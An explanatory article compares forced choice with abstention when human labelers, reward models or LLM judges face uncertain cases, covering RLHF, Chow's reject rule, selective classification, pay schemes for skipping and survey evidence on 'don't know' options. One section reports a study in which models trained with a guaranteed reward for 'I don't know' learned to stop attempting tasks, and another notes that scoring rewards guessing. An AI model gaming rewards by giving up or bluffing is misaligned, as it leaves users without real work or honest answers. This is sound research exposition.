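# Forced choice versus abstention when humans or models judge uncertain cases

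## What can a judge say about an uncertain case?

Forced choice and abstention are the two basic ways of handling a case that a judge cannot settle. In forced choice, the judge must pick a substantive verdict even when unsure. A judge who abstains gives no verdict, whether by answering "can't tell", by skipping the case, or through a rule that withholds low-confidence verdicts. The difference matters in AI because developers train and test language models on very large numbers of verdicts, usually about which of two answers is better, and a good share of those pairs have no clear winner.

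Three kinds of judge supply the verdicts. Paid labelers read a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. A reward model is trained on such preferences to score any answer. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that follows written instructions to grade or compare other models' outputs.

### Where the verdicts go

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses labelers' verdicts to train language models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model produce answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model toward answers that score well.

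The usual link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training fits the scores by minimizing −log P for the answer that the labeler chose. That loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, so training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. A coin flip between two equally good answers has the same effect on the scores as a confident verdict. Many such flips on similar pairs roughly cancel out, but flips that share a bias, such as a preference for the longer answer, do not.

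The formula allows only two outcomes, although statisticians have extended it to cover ties. A standard reward model can't abstain either, since it returns a number for every answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that the gap between such models' scores for two answers was about as large when human annotators had disagreed about the pair as when they had agreed.

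Some developers don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Its loss comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, so standard DPO also needs a winner and a loser in every pair.

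LLM judges became popular because human preferences are expensive to collect. The prompt for MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, ends with three permitted verdicts: A is better, B is better, or a tie (reproduced in Lambert). Developers use such judges to compare models and to produce preference data in place of people. The practice has also spread well outside model development. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists proposals to use LLM judges in scientific peer review, the grading of student work, content moderation and hiring.

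### Five reasons for being unsure

Suppose a user asks what causes the tides. Answer A correctly explains in two sentences that the moon's gravity is the main cause and the sun's gravity adds a smaller part. Answer B runs to five paragraphs, explains why tides are stronger at new and full moon, and gives a figure for the world's largest tidal range that looks too high. A labeler who has to choose the better answer may hesitate for different reasons, and the right remedy depends on the reason.

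The answers may be nearly equal in quality. The labeler has weighed the extra explanation against the doubtful figure and found that they cancel out. The accurate verdict is then a tie, meaning that the answers are about equally good, and further work on the pair would be wasted. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models, are consistent with this. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models, and 21.1% where the decisive votes gave neither model much of a lead.

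Doubt can also come from the criterion. If the instructions ask only for "the more helpful answer", the labeler cannot know whether length counts in B's favor or how much one wrong number should matter. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, distinguish ambiguity, where the task can be interpreted in more than one way, from vagueness, where it is unclear where to draw the line. Either can make a case indeterminate, meaning that the criterion allows more than one reasonable verdict, even from a fully informed judge. The task designer then has to rewrite the instructions or accept both verdicts as legitimate.

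Such cases seem to be common. Zhang and colleagues found clear disagreement about the better answer in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two preference datasets. In samples of these disagreements, differing tastes in length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, respectively, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. But annotators can disagree about a pair while each feels certain, so these figures are an imperfect guide to how often a single labeler is in doubt.

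A labeler may not know whether the tidal figure is right. *Annotation Uncertainty in the Context of Grammatical Change* (2021) treats this as uncertainty about the annotator's knowledge, which more information can reduce, whereas ambiguity in the language itself remains however much the annotator learns. The sensible response to missing knowledge is to escalate the case to a search, a stronger model or an expert. Escalation does not help with items that Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call "impossible" because the data do not contain enough information to determine the label. If answer B referred to a diagram that the labeler could not see, an oceanographer could not judge it either, and the designer would have to supply the diagram or drop the item.

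A harder kind of doubt arises when the answers are good in different ways. Suppose A is safer and B is richer, and the labeler cannot say how much richness would make up for a given loss of safety. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the standard way to tell this from a tie, the small improvement test. The labeler compares B with a version of A that is slightly but plainly better than the original, for instance because its second sentence is clearer. If A and B were exactly equal, the improved A would have to beat B, so if the labeler still has no preference, the two were not equal. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) similarly distinguishes indifference, where nothing the person cares about is at stake, from conflict, where strong priorities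 favor opposite choices.

Since more facts will not settle this kind of conflict, a judge needs to deliberate about the priorities themselves or record that the conflict exists. Wang notes, however, that a minority of philosophers think hard choices are hard only because people do not know which option is better. On that view, this kind of doubt is also a lack of knowledge, but one that a search engine could not fix.

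Finally, the labeler may not have made the effort. Someone who skimmed B and never reached the figure is unsure for reasons unrelated to the pair. Survey researchers call it satisficing when people save effort by giving an answer that is just good enough. The annotation team members whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed mentioned fatigue and shortcuts such as labeling by keyword. The remedies are retraining, feedback or removing the annotator, but they do harm when low effort isn't the cause. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated widespread disagreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although so much disagreement more likely meant that the tasks were ambiguous or impossible.

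### Seven response formats

A labeler can express only what the response format allows. A labeler might lean slightly toward A, not have checked the tidal figure, and think a reasonable person could choose either answer.

| Format | What the labeler enters | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | A | That the leaning was slight, and why |
| Choice with a tie option | Tie | The leaning; whether the answers are equal or the labeler is stuck |
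| Graded strength | A is slightly better | Whether the gap is small or the labeler is unsure of it |
| "Can't tell" option | Can't tell | The leaning, and usually the reason for the doubt |
| Skip | Nothing | Everything, including whether the labeler read the pair |
| Response set | A and B are both reasonable | Which of the two the labeler leans toward |
| Verdict with confidence | A, confidence 2 out of 5 | The reason for the low confidence |

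*BayesJudge* (2026) proves that forced binary verdicts cannot reveal how often judges saw a tie. For a given pair, let πA be the probability that a judge prefers A, πT the probability that the judge sees a tie, and a the share of those ties that go to A when the judge has to choose. The rate of A verdicts is then q = πA + a·πT. A rate of 60% could mean that 60% of judges prefer A and nobody sees a tie, or that 40% prefer A, 40% see a tie, and half of the ties go to A. Collecting more forced verdicts gives a more precise estimate of q but does not help distinguish between these explanations.

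Designers sometimes fix the value of *a* by rule. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) instructed labelers to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. This makes the forced verdicts more consistent, but it records ties as preferences for brevity.

A tie option avoids that problem but raises another, because judges have different thresholds for calling a tie. In a crowdsourcing experiment in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), agreement between judges was about 0.25 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the analysis merged ties with one of the two answers. It fell to 0.07 when the analysis only distinguished ties from non-ties. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulates observers who answer "no preference" whenever a difference falls below a personal threshold. Counting each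 such answer as half a vote for each side made the estimates more precise but also made them understate the real differences, and this bias was large enough to offset the gain in precision. A statistical model of the ties could in principle remove the bias.

Instructions can also blur what a tie means. *Aya Model* (2024) instructed its labelers to use tie labels sparingly, "only if you really can't decide". With that wording, a tie could mean that the two answers were equally good or that the labeler couldn't choose between them, and nobody can tell afterwards which was meant.

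Graded scales keep more detail. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces the judge to favor one option. Developers often discard the extra detail and train the reward model only on which option the judge favored.

"Can't tell" is most useful when it is separate from other answers, but designers do not always separate it. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators a separate tie label but combined "both bad", which is a judgment about the answers, with "cannot judge" in a fourth option. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gave labelers a narrower option, "neither response is valid", for egregious failures only. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (Klugmann and Kondermann, 2025) also keeps the distinction in its analysis, using a measure of ambiguity that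 treats an explicit "can't solve" differently from a split between categories that are hard to tell apart.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) introduces response sets, in which the judge selects every reasonable option. On a yes/no question, this lets the judge also answer "both". A "maybe" option would carry the same information if judges always used it to mean that both answers are reasonable. Response sets suit a judge who has doubts about the criterion, but they do little for one who thinks only one verdict can be right and does not know which.

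None of the seven formats records the reason for a judge's doubt unless the designer asks for it. The annotation guidelines in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) come close to requiring it. Annotators of evaluative language tick one box if more than one label seems to apply and another if they are not sure their choice is correct. They add a short note when they tick the second box.

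### Real leaning or manufactured noise

A forced verdict may reveal a real leaning that the judge would otherwise have withheld, or it may add noise that looks like a preference in the data. Whether to force a verdict depends on which of these it does.

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, have argued over the same point. *Are you sure?* calls forced choice the gold standard for measuring perceptual thresholds, because it keeps the observer's private cutoff for reporting a stimulus from affecting the measurement. But half of all pure guesses between two options are correct, so experimenters need roughly twice as many trials. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) argues that guessing creates a further problem. Observers who guess may favor one response, and experimenters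 cannot separate this bias from what the observers perceived using forced-choice data. The paper proposes adding a third response for indecision.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) provides some good evidence that LLM judges can have leanings their scores don't show. A judge built on GPT-5 first scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100 and often gave two answers the same score. On 3,662 such pairs where the reference standard did have a preference, comparing the two answers directly produced a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%, against about 50% for guessing. The equal scores had therefore hidden differences that the judge could often detect. The result supports direct comparison more than forced choice, though, because the judge could answer "tie" and rarely did. The test also left out every pair on which the reference standard had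 no preference.

The opposing case rests on those omitted pairs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls current alignment "flawed from the start" because people who supply preference data generally cannot report that two options are incomparable. This seems too strong a verdict on the whole practice, but that option is missing, and a tie option is not a substitute. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which indecision amounts to random variation between decisive answers. Forcing a choice does no damage if that assumption holds, but if people in conflict fall back on a habit or a single favored feature, the model learns the habit as if it were a value. In their simulations, such distortions reduced accuracy greatly on some measures and modestly on others. Letting the simulated person report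 indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed.

Flanigan and Si also examined transcripts of 20 interviews in which people chose between kidney recipients, and found signs of indecision in 18 of them. These signs do not prove that the eventual choice was arbitrary. A more direct check is to show the same judge the same pair again later. An arbitrary choice will often change, while a real leaning should mostly persist, although a fixed bias toward long answers will persist too. Few researchers do this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which 56 reported whether annotators agreed with their own earlier labels.

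## When is it worth declining to give a verdict?

A judge who leans slightly toward one answer can report the leaning or withhold it. Selective prediction, a field of statistics and machine learning, studies predictors that may decline to answer. Under its approach, the choice depends on how likely the judge is to be right, how bad an error would be, and how bad it would be to leave the case undecided.

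### The break-even confidence

C. K. Chow described the standard rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a correct verdict costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c. If the judge's preferred verdict is right with probability p, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining costs c whatever the truth is. The judge should therefore give a verdict when 1 − p is no more than c, which means

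p ≥ 1 − c

If an abstention is a quarter as bad as an error, the judge should answer when its confidence is at least 0.75. When there are only two possible verdicts, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5. A judge comparing two answers therefore has no reason to abstain if an abstention is more than half as bad as an error, and forced choice is then the right format.

Some errors are worse than others, so the general rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares expected losses. The judge finds the verdict with the lowest expected loss, and abstains if abstaining has a lower loss still. Suppose a content moderator thinks a post has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and assigns a loss of 10 to passing a dangerous post and 1 to removing a harmless one. The expected loss is 2 for passing the post and 0.8 for removing it.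 The moderator should remove the post, although it is probably harmless, unless abstaining has a loss below 0.8.

Exam scoring leads to the same rule. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose L points. Answering has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is at least zero when

p ≥ L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 3 points makes the break-even confidence 0.75, and a penalty of 9 makes it 0.9. The two forms match when c = 1/(1 + L).

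*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a reward that developers have used to train language models to say "I don't know". It shows that with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is a 50% chance of being right. That threshold matters for an open question, where the best guess may be only 10% likely to be right. It has no effect on a comparison of two answers, because the preferred verdict is always at least 50% likely to be right. A designer who wants a judge to withhold verdicts on close calls needs a penalty above 1.

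Many tests don't penalize wrong answers, so guessing is worthwhile at any confidence above zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a model that admits when it is unsure with an otherwise similar model that always guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on any test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. They argue that developers should change how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

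Models in training respond to these rewards roughly as the rule predicts, and too large a reward for abstaining can teach them to stop trying. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on grade-school math with a guaranteed reward b for "I don't know" and a reward r for a correct answer. They also set up logic and coding tasks where one verdict always earned a reward and the other earned one only if it passed a check. If the model succeeds with probability p, trying is worth more than the guaranteed reward when pr is greater than b. No run that started above this threshold ended with the model taking the guaranteed reward at least 80% of the time. In six of the seven conditions, they also found a reward setting below the threshold at which every run with a working checker ended that way. Some runs that started just below the threshold avoided this outcome because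 the model's success rate improved quickly enough during training.

### Coverage and selective risk

For a judge who sometimes abstains, *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines coverage as the share of cases the judge decides, and risk as the average loss on those cases. Later work calls this risk selective risk. When every error counts equally, selective risk is the error rate among the verdicts given.

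The table below lists ten invented cases, from the most confident verdict to the least. Each row shows the result if the judge decides that case and all those above it, and abstains on the rest. The total penalty is 1 for each error plus 0.25 for each abstention.

| Case | Confidence | Verdict | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | Right | 10% | 0% | 2.25 |
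| 2 | 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.92 | Wrong | 30% | 33% | 2.75 |
| 4 | 0.90 | Right | 40% | 25% | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.86 | Right | 50% | 20% | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0.81 | Right | 60% | 17% | 2.00 |
| 7 | 0.77 | Right | 70% | 14% | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.66 | Wrong | 80% | 25% | 2.50 |
| 9 | 0.58 | Right | 90% | 22% | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.52 | Wrong | 100% | 30% | 3.00 |

Chow's threshold of 0.75 falls between cases 7 and 8, and stopping there gives the lowest total penalty. Forcing a verdict on all ten cases gives a penalty of 3. Stopping after case 2 avoids every error but gives a penalty of 2. Compared with stopping after case 7, it withholds four more correct verdicts to avoid one more error.

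Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. With ten cases, a single confident error (case 3) makes the curve jump. With thousands of cases and a good measure of confidence, selective risk usually rises fairly steadily with coverage. Selective risk means little without coverage, since a judge who abstains on every case makes no errors.

A judge who must never give a wrong verdict may have to decline many cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener study a strategy that gives a verdict only when every rule consistent with the training data agrees on the case. If one of those rules is the true one, the strategy never errs. But they prove that for some common families of rules and some distributions of cases, any method that guarantees zero errors must decline every case.

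More modest error targets can often be met while still giving a verdict on most cases. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used an image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of small photographs in ten categories. With a target error rate of 1%, it gave a verdict on 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, it gave a verdict on 96%. These figures imply that roughly three in four of the verdicts withheld under the 1% target were correct, so anyone judging those images again would mostly be repeating correct work.

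A designer can set a penalty for abstaining, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy: accept cases below some level of expected loss and reject those above it. This helps because the penalty can be hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how many needless handovers are as bad as one error.

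### When confidence is a poor guide

Abstention reduces errors only if the judge is less confident on the cases it gets wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two measures of confidence for the same classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they looked at the error rate when a network classified only the 60% of images it was most confident about. The rate was 10% when confidence was measured by the network's highest output score, and more than 20% when it was measured by how much the output varied as parts of the network were randomly switched off.

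A designer who wants a particular error rate only needs scores that rank the cases, because labeled examples can be used to find the right threshold. Applying Chow's rule directly also requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If such verdicts are right only 65% of the time, a threshold of 0.75 still accepts them, even though abstaining would have a lower expected loss.

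A model can rank cases well by confidence overall but badly within a group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading cues. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

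Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half of all cases. In the second-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, which widened the gap between the two groups from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the model identified hair color in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more. The model was more likely to be wrong about members of that group when it was more confident.

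Jones and colleagues explain this with the distribution of margins. A verdict's margin is its confidence, counted as positive if the verdict is right and negative if it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the cases with margins near zero, where right and wrong verdicts are most evenly mixed. They prove that, for symmetric distributions that meet a further condition on their shape, raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if it started at 50% or higher and lowers it otherwise.

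When the shorter answer is better, an LLM judge that prefers long answers might well abstain on the close calls but still make confident mistakes. Abstention is therefore a weak remedy for systematic bias, and a designer should check selective risk separately for the kinds of cases where bias is likely.

Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained models to minimize loss on the worst-performing group. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group, but the training required group labels, which developers often lack. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) instead changed the abstention rule to also reject predictions that seem unfair. This reduced the differences between groups in error rates and rates of favorable decisions among the cases the model still decided.

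Abstention rates can also differ between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines models that predict students' answers and abstain on 20% of cases. Abstention rates were between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the rise to harder questions and does not consider it unfair. That seems reasonable, but equal abstention rates do not guarantee equal accuracy, and higher rates still mean someone waits longer.

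### Who decides the remaining cases?

The loss from an abstention depends on what happens next. If a reviewer takes over, the loss is roughly c = h + e, where h is the cost of the review and e is the reviewer's error rate on the cases passed on. Both c and h are measured as fractions of the loss from an error. If h is 0.1 and the reviewer is wrong 15% of the time, c is 0.25. But the cases passed on are harder than average. If the reviewer is wrong on 45% of them, c is 0.55, and a judge choosing between two answers should never abstain.

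*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) models treatment decisions in which abstaining means deferring to an expert or a safe default. In this model, abstaining is worth as much as a random guess plus a fixed bonus. Under the same assumption, abstaining from a choice between two verdicts is worthwhile when confidence in the more likely one is below 0.5 plus the bonus. If the fallback is no better than a coin flip, the bonus is zero and abstaining gains nothing.

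Human reviewers may not be a good fallback. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen et al., 2025) cites a study in which most decisions to override an algorithm were either no better than random or systematically favored already advantaged people. A small subset of decision-makers outperformed the model, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance. The study is only indirect evidence about reviewers who work alone, because people who override an algorithm have seen its prediction.

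Escalation also fails when competent reviewers disagree. Suppose 60% of them would choose answer A, and an error means disagreeing with a reviewer picked at random. A judge who answers A is then wrong 40% of the time, and no expert can do better. Escalating can't lower that error rate and adds the expense of a review, so the judge should answer A. But the designer may most need to know that the reviewers were split. Chow's rule minimizes the expected loss from errors and abstentions, and that loss doesn't account for the value of recording that a criterion was unclear.

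### Keep the verdict and add a confidence

One argument against letting judges abstain at all is that abstaining discards information. If a judge reports "A, confidence 0.6", anyone can later apply a threshold of 0.75 and treat the case as an abstention, but someone who has only the abstention cannot recover the verdict or the confidence. Reporting both also lets users set different thresholds depending on how serious an error would be. In the ten-case example, a designer could keep nine verdicts for a rough survey and four for a safety test without asking the judge again.

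The discarded verdicts can be very useful when combined. Suppose eleven judges, whose errors are independent, each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two answers. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, they would all abstain, and the designer would learn nothing about which answer is better. If they must choose, the majority is right about 75% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the judges share a bias.

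Sargeant and colleagues make a related argument about decisions on loans and criminal sentences. They consider two options: withholding uncertain predictions from the person who decides, or showing every prediction and marking the uncertain ones with a yellow flag. Withholding discards information that could still improve a close decision. It also sends some people through a slower and less consistent process, and groups poorly represented in the training data may be overrepresented among them. They conclude that flags are easier to defend under British discrimination law but are unsure whether flags improve decisions. A loan officer may accept the prediction despite the flag, or treat the flag as a reason to refuse the loan.

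The argument for recording both also depends on the confidence being honest and easy to obtain. Asking for a number adds work to every case, and the number may be badly calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning which rewards only correct answers often makes language models' calibration worse. It proposes adding a Brier score to the reward, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states 0.7, and 0.30 if it claims certainty. Honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty, but it doesn't ensure that a model will act on its stated confidence.

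Even a calibrated confidence score doesn't show why the judge was unsure. The case for requiring a verdict with a confidence score is therefore strong when the alternative is a bare "can't tell" or a skip, and weaker when the alternative is an abstention that gives a reason. Where a designer can check calibration on labeled cases, recording a verdict and a confidence score seems the better default, with a separate way to report that the criterion is unclear.

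### Paying judges to skip

Abstaining when unsure also has to be in the judge's interest. Suppose a labeler earns 10 cents for each verdict that agrees with a reference answer and nothing otherwise. Guessing between two options by coin flip earns 5 cents on average, while skipping earns nothing. Paying per completed question also rewards guessing over skipping, and Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, blame this practice for many of the errors in crowdsourced labels.

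Their alternative is to hide a few questions with known answers among the rest. The designer chooses a confidence T below which workers should skip. The worker's pay starts at a base amount, and each hidden question multiplies it by 1/T for a correct answer, by 1 for a skip and by 0 for a wrong answer. Answering with confidence p multiplies the expected pay by p/T, while skipping leaves it unchanged. A worker who wants to maximize expected pay will therefore answer exactly when p is greater than T.

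In Shah and Zhou's example, T is 0.5 and there are three hidden questions. The pay starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents. A question with two options needs a higher threshold. With T at 0.75, the pay would start at 33.75 cents and rise to 45, 60 and 80.

A simpler scheme pays separately for each hidden question: a full share of the budget for a correct answer, T times that share for a skip, and nothing for an error. It also makes honest skipping optimal, but it pays more to people who answer at random. On three hidden questions with two options each, they would earn an average of 40 cents out of 80, compared with 10 cents under the multiplying scheme. Shah and Zhou prove that theirs is the only scheme that rewards honest skipping and pays the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted hidden question wrong.

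They tested their schemes on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with over 900 worker-task pairs. Data quality improved consistently, often by a factor of two or more, at the same or lower total cost. But the rule is harsh on careful workers. Someone who answers three hidden questions, each with a 90% chance of being right, has a 27% chance of losing all pay above the guaranteed minimum.

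The larger obstacle for preference data is that the scheme needs questions with exactly one correct answer. A designer could hide pairs with an obvious winner among the others, but nobody needs to skip those. Treating the majority's choice as the correct answer on closer pairs would reward labelers for predicting what others will say, even when a minority view is reasonable.

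## What do people do when "don't know" is on offer?

People may choose "don't know" because they are tired, or avoid it because they do not want to look ignorant, whereas Chow's rule assumes a judge who abstains only when an error is too likely. Survey researchers have studied both habits for decades because they have to decide whether to include a "don't know" option in their questionnaires.

### Invented answers or saved effort?

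One argument for offering a no-opinion option is that it keeps invented answers out of the data. This argument goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no view and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the preference data used to train AI contain them too.

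The rival account is satisficing, in which respondents choose "don't know" to save effort. To report an opinion, a respondent has to understand the question, recall what is relevant, weigh it and match the result to one of the options. Choosing "don't know" lets the respondent skip most of that work. A survey that offers it may therefore miss real opinions that respondents would have reported if they had to choose.

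Krosnick and colleagues (2002) tested the two accounts in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, using nine experiments in three household surveys. Respondents were more likely to choose the no-opinion option if they had less education, answered secretly rather than aloud, reached the question late in the survey, or put little effort into answering. The effects of effort and question position are the better evidence for satisficing, because getting tired doesn't change how much a respondent knows. Less educated people may simply have had fewer opinions to report.

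Krosnick and colleagues measured the quality of answers by checking whether people answered consistently over time and whether their answers changed when the researchers varied the question. Neither measure was worse where the option was missing, though both should have been if people without opinions had been guessing. The researchers concluded that offering the option may not improve the data and may prevent them from measuring some meaningful opinions.

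Many survey organizations still follow that advice. But the interviews took place around 1990, face to face or by telephone, where respondents can usually say "I don't know" even if the interviewer hasn't offered it. A web page with only two buttons puts more pressure on people to choose.

### The same test online

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, repeated the comparison online in a pre-registered experiment. They asked 4,810 American adults whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Half saw a "don't know" option, and everyone could skip questions.

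When "don't know" wasn't offered, people skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. When it was, they chose it or skipped 2,868 times, or 15%, so a skip button is a poor substitute for an explicit "don't know" option. The rate of "don't know" was 38.5% for the estate tax, 20% for a cut in capital gains tax, and about 6% to 13% for the other six issues.

Average support for the policies was 67.3% of all respondents without a "don't know" option and 58.8% with it. If the option did not change anyone else's answer, the people who would have said "don't know" split about 57 to 43 when they had to choose. That is closer to an even split than the overall result, as the non-attitude account would predict.

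These near-guesses had little effect on the overall balance of opinion. Among people who took a side, offering the option moved the average result only 1 percentage point further from an even split, which was not statistically significant. The effect was larger among the 18% of respondents who answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly. Without the option, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. With it, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. Their support for the abortion policy rose by 7.2 points and for an infrastructure bill by 5.6 points, while support among the best-informed respondents barely changed. On both issues, offering the option reversed which group appeared more supportive.

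But on capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, the less informed respondents did not move in the expected direction. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that some people without an opinion may have relied on a simple consideration instead of guessing at random, in which case their answers would not cancel out.

People who gave an opinion were also more confident on average when "don't know" was offered, by 0.2 standard deviations. Elkjær and Wlezien treat this as evidence for non-attitudes, but it does not distinguish well between people with no opinion and people with faint leanings. Those with faint leanings are probably the most tempted to choose "don't know" because it is easier, and average confidence among the remaining people would also rise if they did.

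Questions with correct answers allow a more direct test. In *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses*, Ghassim reports 2021 experiments with more than 32,000 people in ten countries. Offering "I don't know" increased non-answers most on knowledge questions. It lowered the share of correct answers among all responses but raised it among substantive ones. Ghassim concludes that the option causes some satisficing (giving an easy response to avoid effort), but that its likely benefits grow as questions become more demanding.

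The drop in correct answers may reflect fewer lucky guesses rather than lost knowledge. Suppose 60 of 100 people know the answer to a question with two options, and the other 40 guess. About 80 will be right. If the 40 say "don't know" instead, only 60 people will be right, but every answer given will be correct. In selective prediction terms, coverage has fallen from 100% to 60% and selective risk from about 20% to zero.

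Pew Research Center's *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* (2023) shows that letting people decline to answer can mainly reduce moderate answers. Researchers gave half of their online panels in the United States and Australia the option "Never heard of this person" in questions about foreign leaders. Without it, 34% of Americans had "some confidence" in India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and 42% had "not too much". With it, those shares fell by 14 and 17 points, while the shares with a lot of confidence or none at all hardly changed. When Australians rated Chinese universities, a "Not sure" option cut the share who chose "average" from 47% to 33%.

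The missing mild answers could have been non-attitudes or weak but real opinions. For Modi, non-attitudes seem more likely, since someone with a real opinion of him would have little reason to say they had never heard of him. A "not sure" answer is more ambiguous. Pew Research Center was inclined to offer such options in future online surveys, partly because they rarely changed how countries compared. American confidence in Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, differed by 11 points between the two formats, but confidence in him ranged from 16% to 76% across the other countries surveyed.

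### The hidden don't know

A respondent with no opinion can also choose the middle of the scale. "Neither agree nor disagree" is true of someone who has never thought about the matter, and it sounds better than admitting ignorance. In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) call such an answer a "hidden don't know".

In face-to-face interviews, researchers asked 3,113 people in Britain about one of three unfamiliar topics (the European Commission's performance, nanotechnology or genetically modified food). Anyone who chose the "neither/nor" midpoint then had to say whether they had an opinion in the middle or no real opinion. Only 16%, 13% and 25% of them, respectively, said they had an opinion in the middle. After also classifying people's explanations in their own words, the researchers concluded that between three quarters and nine tenths of midpoint answers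 were hidden don't knows.

For the European Commission, 30% of respondents chose the midpoint, but only about 5% of the sample said they held a neutral view. The error also affected comparisons between groups. Men and people interested in politics appeared significantly more positive about the Commission, but neither difference was significant after the researchers reclassified the hidden don't knows. This was partly because fewer answers remained.

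Satisficing does not explain these answers well. Among people with no opinion, those who said they were interested in politics or science were more likely to choose the midpoint than to admit they didn't know. Sturgis and colleagues infer that people who feel they ought to have a view choose the midpoint to save face.

The evidence is mixed on whether offering a "don't know" option makes people choose the midpoint less often. Sturgis and colleagues added the option for a new sample of 2,084 people and found no effect on midpoint answers to either of the two questions they repeated. Wetzelhütter (2020), in *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?*, found a large effect among 1,282 Austrian university students. Students who had a midpoint but no "don't know" option chose the midpoint for an average of 7.09 out of 20 questions, compared with 3.95 when both options were available.

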